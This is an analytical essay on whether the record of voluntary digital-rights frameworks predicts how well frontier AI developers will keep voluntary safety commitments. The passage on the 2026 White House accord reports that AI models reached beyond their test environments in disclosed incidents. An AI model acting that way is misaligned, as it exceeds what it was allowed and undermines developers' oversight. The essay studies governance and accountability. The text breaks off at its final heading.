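# What the record of voluntary digital-rights frameworks predicts for voluntary AI safety commitments

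## Voluntary promises on digital rights and on AI safety

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company that no law requires it to make. Since 2008, some technology companies have promised to protect their users' privacy and free expression, especially when a government demands data or censorship. Since 2023, frontier developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the limit of current capability, have promised to test those models for severe risks and to hold back any that they cannot make safe. The digital-rights promises have a record of eighteen years, compared with a little over three for the AI promises. If the two are alike in the ways that matter, the older record gives some idea of how well developers will keep their AI promises.

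"Voluntary" describes how a promise began, even if a law later requires the same thing. California's Senate Bill 53, for instance, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow the kind of safety policy that several of them had already adopted voluntarily.

### Where the digital-rights promises came from

The digital-rights promises grew out of the conduct of Yahoo and Google in China. In the mid-2000s Yahoo gave the Chinese authorities account data that helped them convict the journalist Shi Tao, and Google launched a search engine for China that censored its own results. In 2006 members of the US Congress questioned both companies at a public hearing. *The Global Network Initiative*, a chapter in a book on business and human rights, treats the problem as complicity. Governments have the duty to protect citizens' rights, but a company that censors or discloses data on a government's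 behalf takes part in the abuse. The risk is greatest where the rule of law is weak.

A company that faces such a demand alone has little bargaining power. If it refuses, it may lose its licence or endanger its local staff, and a rival may comply anyway. So companies had a reason to want common rules apart from any wish to repair their reputations.

In October 2008 Google, Microsoft and Yahoo launched the Global Network Initiative (GNI) with rights groups, academics and investors. The GNI aims to help companies respect free expression and privacy when governments press them to hand over user data or remove content, according to GFMD's *Global Network Initiative (GNI)*, a guide for media-policy advocates. Its members still come from the same four groups and, according to Global Network Initiative's *Fact Sheet* (2024), from six regions of the world. Growth was slow at first. Facebook joined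 in May 2013 and seven more companies in March 2017, according to Wikipedia's *Global Network Initiative* article.

A company that joins GNI accepts its Principles and sets up internal procedures for handling government demands. In the GNI assessment, an outside assessor periodically reviews how well the company has done this. The assessor's full report stays confidential. Companies help govern GNI even though it reviews them, and members also share their experiences privately and argue together for better laws.

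The second digital-rights framework, the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, is much broader. The political scientist John Ruggie developed the principles over six years, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them unanimously in 2011. They say that states must protect people against abuses that involve business. OHCHR B-Tech's *Bridging governance gaps in the age of technology* (2021) stresses that this duty rests on obligations states already have. Companies should respect human rights whether or not the local government does, and people whose rights a company has harmed should have access to a remedy.

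Under the Guiding Principles, a company respects human rights by carrying out human rights due diligence. The company looks for harm its business does or might do to people, acts to prevent or reduce that harm, checks whether the action worked, and reports the result. The Guiding Principles are not a treaty, and no court or agency enforces them against companies.

GNI and the Guiding Principles differ in scope in a way that matters for a comparison with AI. GNI began with how companies respond to government demands. Under the Guiding Principles, according to OHCHR B-Tech's *Addressing Business Model Related Human Rights Risks* (2021), due diligence should extend to all of a company's activities and relationships, including cases in which the most serious risks are inherent in how it makes money. Sullivan, GNI's first policy director, also argues in *Business and digital rights* that companies'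 commercial interests and business models themselves have major implications for human rights. The severe risks that frontier developers have promised to manage are of this second type, because they arise from the product and can appear without any government demand.

*Digital fiefdoms and human rights*, published on Völkerrechtsblog, argues that certain platforms exist in order to constantly surveil users and workers, so a company's internal due diligence cannot remove the harm without removing the business. On this view, a voluntary framework lets large technology companies turn accountability into public relations. This argument from incentives is plausible, but it doesn't show how often companies have kept their promises when doing so was expensive.

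Ranking Digital Rights (RDR), a research group that published its first index in 2015, assesses companies from outside. Its researchers read what each company has published about its governance and its users' privacy and free expression, and score those policies against a fixed list of indicators. Anyone can use the scores to compare companies or to track one company over time. A high score is evidence of a good published policy, but the company may not follow that policy.

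### The AI commitments, 2023 to 2026

The series of AI commitments began on July 21, 2023, when seven US companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary promises at President Biden's White House. Among other things, they promised to have people inside and outside the company try to provoke dangerous behaviour from their models before release, to protect unreleased models from theft, and to report publicly what their models could and could not do. More companies signed later. None of the promises specified a level of danger at which a company would stop.

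METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, came up with that idea, and Anthropic was the first to put it into practice, in September 2023. The result was the safety framework, a developer's own published policy on how it will test for severe risks and what it will do if a model reaches a danger threshold.

In its framework as of December 2025, OpenAI picks a few areas in which a model could do severe harm, such as biological weapons, and defines two levels of capability in each. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI may then release it only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. A model reaches the "Critical" level if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI then requires safeguards even while it is still building the model.

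In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments turned this practice into a joint commitment, announcing at a summit in Seoul that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories listed in AGORA's archived copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), include nearly all the leading Western developers and one Chinese company, Zhipu.ai. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Each would set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, assess whether its models had crossed them, and continue developing or deploying a model only if it judged that the remaining risk was below them. The strongest commitment applies if a company cannot keep the risk below its thresholds, in which case it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at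 all".

This is a remarkable promise for a company to make, since keeping it could mean giving up a product on which it has spent billions. But the company chooses the threshold and judges whether a model has crossed it, with governments and outside testers contributing "as appropriate". The signatories also reserved the right to change their approach, provided they explained the change publicly.

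By December 2025, twenty companies had joined the Seoul commitments, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve published frameworks. The list included ten of the original sixteen signatories. Ten months after the deadline, it did not include IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu.ai. METR found that nine frameworks had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. The four without conditions for halting development were from Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI, all of which had signed at Seoul.

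Most of the companies at the frontier published the documents they had promised, though no law then required it. But publishing a document is the easiest part of the promise, and some signatories did not do even that. METR's count covers what companies wrote down, so it can't show whether any of them would stop.

In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a separate set of promises called the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found that the text was very close to the Seoul commitments, and identical in places, and thought Seoul had probably inspired it. Both sets include adversarial testing for severe threats and openness about what models can do. But the Seoul signatories concentrated on red lines and what to do when a model crosses one, while the Chinese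 companies promised more on data and infrastructure security and added a specific commitment on open-source models. Singer suggests that Beijing may have found red lines too restrictive when it wanted AI to boost the economy.

The sponsors also differ. An industry alliance guided by China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology led the effort, and a think tank inside that ministry announced it. Singer points out that the alliance's 2019 and 2020 recommendations, along with an industry self-discipline pledge, became the basis for binding Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A Chinese company that signs such a document may reasonably expect regulation to follow. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo had no such expectation when they founded GNI, whose members promise to stand up to governments. Singer hoped that more Chinese companies would join the Seoul commitments and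 publish frameworks in Paris, but METR's list at the end of 2025 contained no Chinese company.

By the summer of 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all wanted outsiders to examine frontier models before public release, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called a break with the industry's old standard of self-reporting. The Trump administration had publicly opposed anything like a drug regulator for AI, but fears about cyberattacks had already led it to improvise regulation twice that summer, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. But the next step was another voluntary commitment, the 2026 White House accord, which six US companies signed on September 29.

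### Why the older record might predict the newer one

Google and Microsoft helped found GNI, Facebook joined before it became Meta, and all three made voluntary AI safety commitments in Washington in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024. How they behaved when a digital-rights promise became inconvenient is direct evidence about how they treat promises. It is much weaker evidence about OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which did not exist when GNI began. The argument about those companies has to rest on incentives that any company would face.

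A company's main incentive to keep a voluntary commitment is its reputation, since the only penalty for a breach is the reaction of users, employees, investors and governments. That reaction may be severe or mild, and it depends on people finding out about the breach. The company knows much more than they do. A platform knows which government demands it received and what it handed over, and a gag order may forbid it to tell anyone. A frontier AI developer knows what its internal tests showed, how long they ran, and which models it is using in-house before release. In both fields, outsiders see mostly what the company decides to publish. If reputation was too weak to hold companies to their digital-rights promises because breaches stayed hidden, we should expect a similar problem with AI safety commitments.

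The analogy is imperfect, though. Governments have usually been the ones pushing companies to break digital-rights promises, but they hosted the events where companies made the AI promises. Pressure to break an AI promise is more likely to come from a rival about to release a stronger model. A digital-rights framework that companies honour nine times in ten would still do a great deal of good for users' privacy, whereas a single breach of an AI safety commitment might cause the catastrophe it exists to prevent. Other differences favour the AI promises. For example, any competent outsider can test a released model, but nobody outside a platform can search its records of government demands.

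### GNI's own view of AI governance

GNI has done the most to connect the two fields. Global Network Initiative's *Artificial Intelligence & Emerging Technologies* page takes the position that AI does not call for a new way of thinking about governance, and that guidance should build on existing practice in business and human rights. GNI has begun to look at members' AI policies in its assessments. It has also held meetings for members and others on how its traditional subjects apply to AI, which Abdalla (2026) wrote up in *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* and Yang (2026) in *Evolving Human Rights Due Diligence and Impact Assessments in the Age of AI*. GNI's director, Jason Pielemeier, expressed the same view in the title of another essay, "The Digital Rights Double-Helix", published in November 2026 and listed in Global Network Initiative's *HRDD* archive. One strand of the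 helix is business and human rights, and the other is technology governance.

The bluntest criticism of voluntary AI promises from within GNI came in May 2026, in Tewari and Hickok's (2026) *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety*, a report on two discussions that GNI had co-hosted that February. In a section headed "Governance Gaps and the Voluntarism Problem", they wrote that international AI safety relies largely on commitments that companies and countries may adopt or ignore, and that no independent international institution has the mandate or capacity to check whether they are kept. The participants wanted lasting arrangements for outside testing and reporting, and they wanted large buyers to use procurement to push for safer practice. They drew a historical lesson from cybersecurity, where decades of institution-building produced habits of sharing information that outlasted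 particular rules. That choice is a little odd for a GNI event, because GNI has its own long record with voluntary promises.

In early November, *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the policy proposals of five developers and found that they disagree widely over whether anyone should be able to stop a release. Anthropic wants a new agency with the power to block a dangerous model, Google prefers that developers certify their own models to an industry-funded body under government supervision, and Meta rejects any review before release. On audits, Google proposes that established firms first check whether a company followed its own stated process, which is close to what a GNI assessor does. Pielemeier and colleagues conclude that AI governance most urgently needs to be inclusive, rest on human rights, and assign responsibility and liability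 clearly.

A week later, Pielemeier (2026) compared four open letters in *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*. Employees of frontier companies had written one, which had 1,386 signatures, groups concerned with outside evaluation had organised two more, and the fourth came from a project that GNI co-leads. All four treat independent oversight as essential, but few people signed more than one, and Pielemeier sees this as a serious lack of coordination. The letter from GNI's own project claims that assessments work better when companies, civil society, academics and technical experts have developed the framework together. GNI has worked in roughly this way since 2008. Whether its assessments have been effective is an empirical question, and GNI is not the best judge because it has an obvious interest in the answer.

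These writings mostly recommend how AI should be governed. A forecast instead requires comparing what companies did under the digital-rights frameworks with what frontier developers have done since 2023, separately for each part of a voluntary commitment, from its wording to its enforcement. Where the two match, the next step is to look for a difference between the fields that could make the match misleading. For example, if GNI's confidential assessments rarely exposed a broken promise, and developers also keep their test results to themselves, that would suggest that broken AI promises will rarely be exposed either, unless outsiders who test released models can find what the developers left out. Kept promises need the same care, because a company that honours a commitment when doing so is easy has given little evidence of what it will do when a rival is ahead.

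## What the promises require

A company breaks a promise only if it does something the wording rules out. The digital-rights promises and the AI promises both rule out little, so a company can behave badly for some time without breaking them.

### GNI's good-faith standard

Members of the Global Network Initiative (GNI) undertake to implement its Principles. At each assessment, GNI's board considers whether the company is making "a good faith effort" to do so "with improvement over time" (*GNI Assessment Toolkit*, 2024), rather than whether it has fully implemented them. The board considers the company's record over the whole review period, usually two or three years.

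It is hard to think of a single act that would fail this test. Suppose a member company gives a journalist's emails to a government that wants to jail her. The company could still pass. If its lawyers reviewed the demand and tried to narrow it, the company made an effort. If a local manager panicked and skipped the review, the company broke its own procedure, but one lapse among thousands of demands is poor evidence of bad faith, and retraining the manager would count as improvement.

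A company would probably fail only if it showed a pattern of misconduct, such as having no procedure for years or knowingly letting staff ignore the one it had. Even then, good faith depends partly on intention, which outsiders can rarely prove. The improvement requirement is also relative to where the company started, so a company with terrible procedures can meet it even if they are still bad after the changes.

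GNI has a decent reason for judging effort, since its members can't promise an outcome that a government controls. They also run very different businesses. Equipment vendors, for example, don't typically receive government demands, so GNI encourages them to focus on vetting customers before a sale.

This reason applies to only some AI promises. A frontier developer decides whether to test a model, publish the results and release it, so it could make firm promises about all three. It has much less control over what people manage to do with a released model, so an honest company may be able to promise only effort.

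### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul signatories' one firm-sounding promise, not to develop or deploy a model that is too dangerous, is conditional. In AGORA's copy, the clause begins "in the extreme" and applies only "if mitigations cannot be applied to keep risks below the thresholds". To break the promise, a company would have to set a threshold, find that its model had crossed it, conclude that no safeguard would bring the risk back down, and then carry on without first publishing a revised approach. A company that sets its threshold high, tests lightly or is optimistic about its safeguards may never reach the point at which it promised to stop.

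The signatories did not define "severe" or "intolerable" risk. They promised to assess risks before deployment, but before and during training only "as appropriate", a phrase that occurs four times in a short text. They promised public transparency except where it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", and each company judges for itself what is disproportionate. They also promised to explain "how, if at all," outsiders help assess their risks and their adherence to their own frameworks, so a company could comply by explaining that outsiders play no part.

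Some of the text is more exact. The promise to publish a safety framework had a deadline, so METR could later list which companies had published one. The definitions at the end include a sentence that could have removed much of the vagueness: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." Each company had the chance to apply it when writing its own framework.

### How exact the safety frameworks are

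Most companies did not take that chance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, fall into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it did not mention it and 100% if its treatment was exemplary. "We may consider" scored lower than "we will". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two more reviewed all 780 scores.

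Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI came second at 33%, followed by the Emirati company G42 at 24%, Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. The researchers calculated that a company matching the best score achieved on each criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median.

| Dimension | Median | Highest company score | Score from combining the best practices |
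|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |

The 54% is evidence against the complaint that the benchmark is unrealistic, because at least one AI company had already put each of these better clauses in writing. Stelling and colleagues admit that they chose an aspirational benchmark, since other industries had decades to develop their practices. Any one company might still find it hard to adopt all of the clauses. Amazon's detailed security commitments, for instance, draw on its own cloud encryption service.

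The parts of the frameworks that an outsider would most need to identify a breach are among the weakest. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for numerical danger thresholds. Many relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift" (uplift is the extra help a model gives someone trying to do harm) without saying how much help is meaningful. No company set a numerical standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions). OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but it did not say what probability of such harm it would accept.

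The best score for halting development when safeguards prove inadequate was 50%, shared by Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". But METR, in its own comparison, listed xAI among the companies with no conditions for halting development. A journalist has little hope of showing that xAI broke a promise to halt when two groups of specialists disagree about whether its framework contains one.

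Some frameworks also had a clause that made safeguards depend on what rival developers did, so a company could weaken its protections without breaking its promise. In the version of its framework that Stelling and colleagues scored, Anthropic said it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival had built an equally dangerous model without equivalent protection. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026. OpenAI had a similar provision.

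Companies can make precise commitments when they choose to. Anthropic scored 100% for specifying how often it would test its models, by both elapsed time and growth in computing power. Naver scored 90% for promising a test every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on the same criterion.

The scores measure what companies wrote, so a careful company with a terse framework will score lower than a careless one with a detailed framework. For example, Meta scored slightly above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, which rates companies on a wider range of evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI, the group behind the study, also discloses in it that it helped G42 write the framework that came third. These are good reasons not to rely much on the ranking, but they cast less doubt on the finding that the frameworks are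 vague, because the researchers published the quotations behind every score.

### The 2026 White House accord

The formal title of the 2026 White House accord is most likely "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a news-agency report that quotes the document at length, uses that title. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump had that day ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". He signed the accord alongside executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It is two pages long, and one page is for signatures.

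The companies committed to four layers of controls and audits. They will "implement robust internal controls to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models", covering areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". They will "empower an internal team" to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. They will "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess the same controls. An "independent committee of the board of directors" will oversee the work and receive reports from everyone involved.

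Reporters disagree about how strong the language is. Free Press Journal says companies "must" do these things, while Mascellino says they "should". The clearest commitment comes at the end, where the signatories, as quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), say that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law, but that regardless of any legal requirement "each of our companies are committed to doing this".

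This promise improves on most of the companies' earlier ones because it is easier to check: a reporter can ask whether a company has an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord also concentrates on governance, where the companies' frameworks fell furthest short of the best examples among them. Seven of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues studied scored zero for internal audit. Among the accord's signatories, Google DeepMind scored 12% for governance as a whole and Meta 15%, so both would have to change a good deal to keep this promise.

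The internal team and the external auditor both assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. A company with weak controls would therefore pass if they worked as designed. The reported terms set no level of danger at which a company must stop, no deadline for appointing the auditor, and no duty to publish the auditor's findings.

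Even the promise about hacking is less strict than it looks. Mascellino reports that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. If another model does this, its developer can say that it had controls meant to prevent it and is now fixing them, as the accord provides. GNI members can offer the same defence after a lapse.

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding", and the headline of CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) included the phrase "almost like a constitution". A constitution usually has courts to interpret it, but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing the accord. Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" and said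 the models are so complex that it is very hard for anyone to "get into" them, in which case the promised outside auditors will struggle too.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said at the same briefing that the accord was "a start". Londono (2026) takes a similar view in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute. Londono sees the accord as in many ways a positive step and a path towards a standard for self-regulation, but one that leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

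### Rewriting a vague clause

The xAI shutdown clause shows what it would take to write a promise that outsiders could check. "May" means the company never has to act. "Temporarily" has no minimum length. "Material and unjustifiable" leaves xAI to decide both how large a risk is and whether the benefits excuse it. Here is one possible replacement, limited to biological weapons:

> Before release and every three months afterwards, an outside evaluator named in this policy will try 300 times to get the model to answer questions about making biological weapons. The questions will come from a list the company has not seen. If the model answers any of them correctly, the company will withdraw it from public use within 48 hours and restore it only after a repeat test with no correct answers. The evaluator will publish the date and result of each test within 14 days.

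An outsider could tell whether xAI had kept this promise without knowing its intentions. They could check whether the evaluator's report appeared on time. If the report recorded a failure, anyone with an account could see whether the model was still available two days later.

If the safeguards fail on 1% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 attempts is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. So seeing none is fairly good evidence that the true failure rate is below 1%, at least for the kinds of attempt the evaluator makes.

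xAI would lose a lot by adopting this clause. Suppose its safeguards are very good and fail on only one attempt in a thousand. The model would still have a 26% chance of failing any given test, and about a 70% chance of failing at least one of four tests in a year. Each failure would cut off paying customers, possibly while rivals with worse safeguards kept selling. xAI would also have given an outsider the power to trigger a shutdown, and it could no longer argue that a particular failure was trivial.

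The result of a larger test would depend much less on luck. With 1,000 attempts and up to four failures allowed, the same model would fail a given test less than 1% of the time, while a model whose safeguards failed on 1% of attempts would pass only about 3% of the time. The company would pay for more testing and face far fewer needless shutdowns, but it would still lose its discretion.

It would also take on a legal risk. California's Senate Bill 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. A law like this gives companies a reason both to keep their promises and to write ones that are hard to break.

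### The case for vague wording

Companies have a serious argument for keeping their discretion. Nobody yet knows how to measure many of these dangers well, as the Seoul signatories acknowledged when they cited "the evolving state of the science". A number that looks sensible today may turn out to be far too strict, and the company would shut down a useful model for nothing. Or it may be far too lax, and the company could point to a passed test while the danger grows. The sample clause above has this weakness, because real attackers may use methods that the evaluator never thought of, and a clean result on 300 attempts would be weak evidence of protection against them.

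Exact wording can also leave risks out. xAI's original clause covers any material and unjustifiable risk, including unforeseen ones, while the rewritten clause covers only biological weapons. This matters because almost none of the frameworks commits its company to looking for kinds of risk it doesn't already list. If companies could sign only precise promises, some would presumably sign nothing.

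These arguments justify some of the vagueness, but not most of it. Uncertainty about biology or machine learning is a reason to be cautious about numerical thresholds, but a company can still say who can veto a release, whether internal auditors will check the work, and how often it will run its tests. It can also appoint an executive in charge of risk without resolving that uncertainty, yet the median score for having one was zero.

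A precise promise can still be flexible. The Seoul commitments allow a company to change its approach if it publicly explains why, so it can replace a threshold that proves wrong. Outsiders can then compare the old number with the new one and ask whether the science changed or a competitor released something. If the threshold is vague, the company can relax its standard without changing the text. Stelling and colleagues found that some frameworks had become weaker over time without clear justification, but they could see this only where the earlier text was specific enough to compare.

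The worry about unforeseen risks is easy to address by keeping the general clause and adding exact ones for the dangers that a company already tests for. The worry that companies would refuse to sign is harder to address. A vague promise may still lead a company to hire safety staff and set up procedures that it otherwise wouldn't have, and this could be worth more than a strict promise that only two companies accept. This is a good argument for vague promises, but outsiders still can't tell which signatories are keeping them.

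A company can make up for loosely worded promises by letting outsiders inspect what it actually does. Stelling and colleagues accept that outside audits can provide accountability even without firm public commitments, and they gave credit for this on some criteria. Similarly, GNI's assessors examine a company's procedures and particular cases before the board decides whether the company acted in good faith. Without such access, outsiders could prove few breaches of digital-rights or AI promises even if companies were behaving badly, so a short list of proven breaches is weak evidence of good behavior.

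## What companies disclose and what they do

Outsiders see mostly what companies choose to publish, so researchers on digital rights and on AI have both scored companies by their published documents.

A published policy is still weak evidence of conduct. A company can publish a good policy and ignore it, or follow a good one that it never published. It has a reason to publicise what pleases customers and keep quiet about lapses. It may even keep quiet about good behaviour, as when a telecom operator resists a dictatorship's demands while its engineers live in the country.

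### How RDR scores a company

According to its *Methods & Standards*, Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) now uses 58 indicators, grouped under governance, freedom of expression and privacy. Each indicator consists of narrower questions called elements, and together the indicators cover more than 300 aspects of published policy. For example, one privacy indicator covers a company's process for answering government demands for user data, and another covers how many demands it received and how many it met.

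An element earns 100 points for full disclosure, 50 for partial disclosure and 0 for none. A company's score on an indicator is the average of its elements, leaving out any that don't apply to the company. Suppose an indicator has five elements, and a company makes full disclosure on two, partial disclosure on one and none on another, and has no service to which the fifth applies. The company scores (100 + 100 + 50 + 0) / 4, or 62.5, on that indicator. Its overall score is its average across the indicators.

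One team of researchers answers every element and another checks the answers. RDR then sends the preliminary results to the company. The company may object, but RDR changes a score only if the company can point to a public document. A company could not raise its score by privately showing RDR improper demands it had refused. The rule is sensible because it lets readers check every score, but it means that RDR measures disclosure rather than conduct.

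The scores also have narrower gaps. When a company's policies differ by country, RDR evaluates the one for its home market, so Meta's privacy score is based on what it tells users in the United States. RDR also makes no allowance for laws that forbid disclosure, so a company under a gag order loses the same points as one that prefers secrecy. According to Ranking Digital Rights' *2020 Research Process*, the index evaluates what companies do or don't do "regardless of the reason".

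RDR has always been open about this. In *Holding the “sovereigns of cyberspace” accountable*, written when she directed the project, MacKinnon (2015) called the index "a diagnostic test, not a certification tool". She agreed with critics that somebody should investigate what companies do in secret, and named the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab as a place that does. She defended scoring disclosure on the grounds that society should expect it as a minimum and that companies are much harder to hold to account without it.

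### Results for platforms and telecom companies

World Benchmarking Alliance's *Ranking Digital Rights Index* (2025) covered 14 large platforms. Microsoft came first with 50%, the same score as in 2022, and no company has scored higher in the last three indexes. Google scored 65% in the first index, but that index had only 31 indicators, and RDR has since added harder ones on algorithms and targeted advertising. The drop in the top score therefore doesn't show that companies became more secretive.

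X, formerly Twitter, did become more secretive. It fell from first place to seventh, the largest decline RDR has ever recorded. Ranking Digital Rights' *Executive Summary* (2025) lists what happened after Elon Musk bought the company: X eliminated its human rights team, published no transparency report in 2022 or 2023, and deleted many of the old ones. It also began complying with a larger share of government demands. (X did publish a new report in September 2024, but too late for RDR to count it.)

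Twitter is the best case in the index for thinking that disclosure tracks conduct, since both got worse together after the company was sold. But its score did not predict the decline, because RDR had ranked Twitter first in its last assessment, just before the sale.

Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent improved most, mainly because they disclosed more about governance, such as how they oversee human rights. World Benchmarking Alliance, which housed RDR at the time, attributed the gains to a regulatory crackdown in China and pressure from international investors. It could not tell how the gains translated into practice, because all three companies still disclosed nothing about government demands for censorship and user data, which a Chinese dissident would most want to know about. Half of the 14 companies published no figures on government demands for user data.

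The telecom index of June 2026 shows a similar pattern. The average score across 12 companies rose from 29 in 2022 to 34, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *Executive Summary* (2026). Altiorem's *Ranking digital rights* (2026) lists Telefónica highest at 57%, followed by MTN at 42% and América Móvil at 41%, and Ooredoo lowest at 14%. For the first time, all 12 companies said they carried out some kind of human rights or risk assessment. But only three published the number of network shutdown orders they had received from governments, and the companies as a group disclosed less about shutdowns than they had four years earlier.

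Companies are more willing to describe their procedures than to report how they applied them. América Móvil rose to near the top for explaining how it handles government demands, but it published nothing about how many censorship requests it received. Describing a procedure is easy because it commits the company to very little and doesn't embarrass anyone.

RDR warns against reading too much into the ranking. Ndiwalana, in *Telcos hang up on multistakeholder accountability to facilitate government demands*, gives the example of MTN, which came second overall and had a near-perfect score for explaining how it handles demands for data. MTN's first transparency report included the demands its Iranian affiliate received, and Iran was by far the largest source. MTN later replaced that report with a version without the Iranian figures, and it still leaves them out. The company argues that its 49%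 stake doesn't let it influence the affiliate's decisions. That may be true, but MTN could know the figures without that influence, and it had already published them.

Telenor is one of the few operators that publish figures on shutdown orders, and it says it will resist improper government demands. In 2026, in response to legal action, it admitted that it had given Myanmar's military junta the call logs and location data of suspected opponents after the 2021 coup. It had not disclosed this in its transparency reports.

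In a third example, Fortune (2015) noted that Vodafone ranked highest among telecom companies in the first index a week after admitting a breach of nearly 2,000 customers' data. Even a careful company can suffer a breach of that size, so the breach is weak evidence of whether Vodafone deserved its rank.

### How reports on government demands became normal

The transparency report is the most successful kind of voluntary disclosure in digital rights. It typically gives the number of government demands for user data a company received, often by country or legal basis, and the share it complied with. TSPA's *History of Transparency Reports* traces the idea to worries about companies that gave China data on dissidents or helped the FBI with mass surveillance, the same worries that produced the Global Network Initiative (GNI). Google published the first formal report in April 2010.

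For three years few companies followed. The ACLU lists Twitter, Microsoft, Dropbox, LinkedIn and a handful of smaller firms among those that did, and says others were afraid that publishing surveillance figures would draw attention to them. Advocates spent years urging Facebook to publish its own figures.

In the summer of 2013, Edward Snowden leaked documents about surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Customers began to doubt that American companies could protect their data. Within a year, almost all the major online services were publishing reports, and phone and cable companies had begun to do so. New America's *Case Study #3* describes the leaks as by far the most powerful cause, but also credits competition between companies and a scorecard that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had published since 2011. *Mixed traditions* (Ballard and Parsons, 2022)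 cites a worldwide count of two reporting companies in 2012 and 71 in 2020.

The companies also fought for permission to disclose more. The Christian Science Monitor's *How Google became a champion for government transparency* recounts that, after the leaks, Google asked the US government to let it publish the number and scope of national security requests. Google wanted to rebut press claims that it gave the government unfettered access to users' data. SiliconANGLE's *Google’s transparency report still pretty opaque* (2014) reports that Google and other companies won a partial agreement early the next year. The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 brought further reforms.

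The spread of transparency reports is an encouraging sign that voluntary disclosure can spread without a law, but the companies had an unusually good reason to publish. A transparency report mostly records what governments do, so a company that reports many government demands looks like a victim. A frontier developer that publishes an alarming test result is reporting on its own product. If it loses sales or faces more regulation as a result, its rivals will be less eager to follow than Google's were. Developers will therefore probably be less willing to publish bad news about their models than the record of transparency reports suggests.

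### What the reports leave out

The most obvious omissions from company disclosures are those the law requires. Google's *Transparency Report* explains that the FBI can use a national security letter to obtain identifying information about a subscriber and forbid the company to talk about it. *Government requests for user information double over three years* (Salgado, 2013) reported that requests to Google had more than doubled since 2010, and noted that the figures covered only those Google was allowed to publish. British law bars telecom companies from publishing statistics on domestic interception warrants.

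Other omissions are the company's choice. Ballard and Parsons studied the reports of 13 telecom companies in Canada, Britain and the United States, and found that only AT&T, Verizon and Telefónica fully met their standard for detailed figures. Shaw, a Canadian operator, reported the demands it received in bands of 0 to 100, so readers can't tell whether it received a hundred or none.

In *The (In)effectiveness of Voluntarily Produced Transparency Reports*, Parsons (2017) found that Canadian telecom companies routinely omitted how they helped government surveillance when no law required them to disclose it. Officials can also telephone an operator and ask it to block a website, but none of the 12 companies in RDR's 2026 index reported any censorship demands made through such informal channels.

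Readers could learn little about how the company behaved even from an exact and complete count of demands. If it received 1,000 demands and met 800, it may have refused the 200 that endangered dissidents, or it may have refused 200 that lacked a signature and handed over the dissidents' data with the rest. The published compliance rate would be 80% in both cases, although GNI's promises are about the difference between them.

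### What disclosure has achieved

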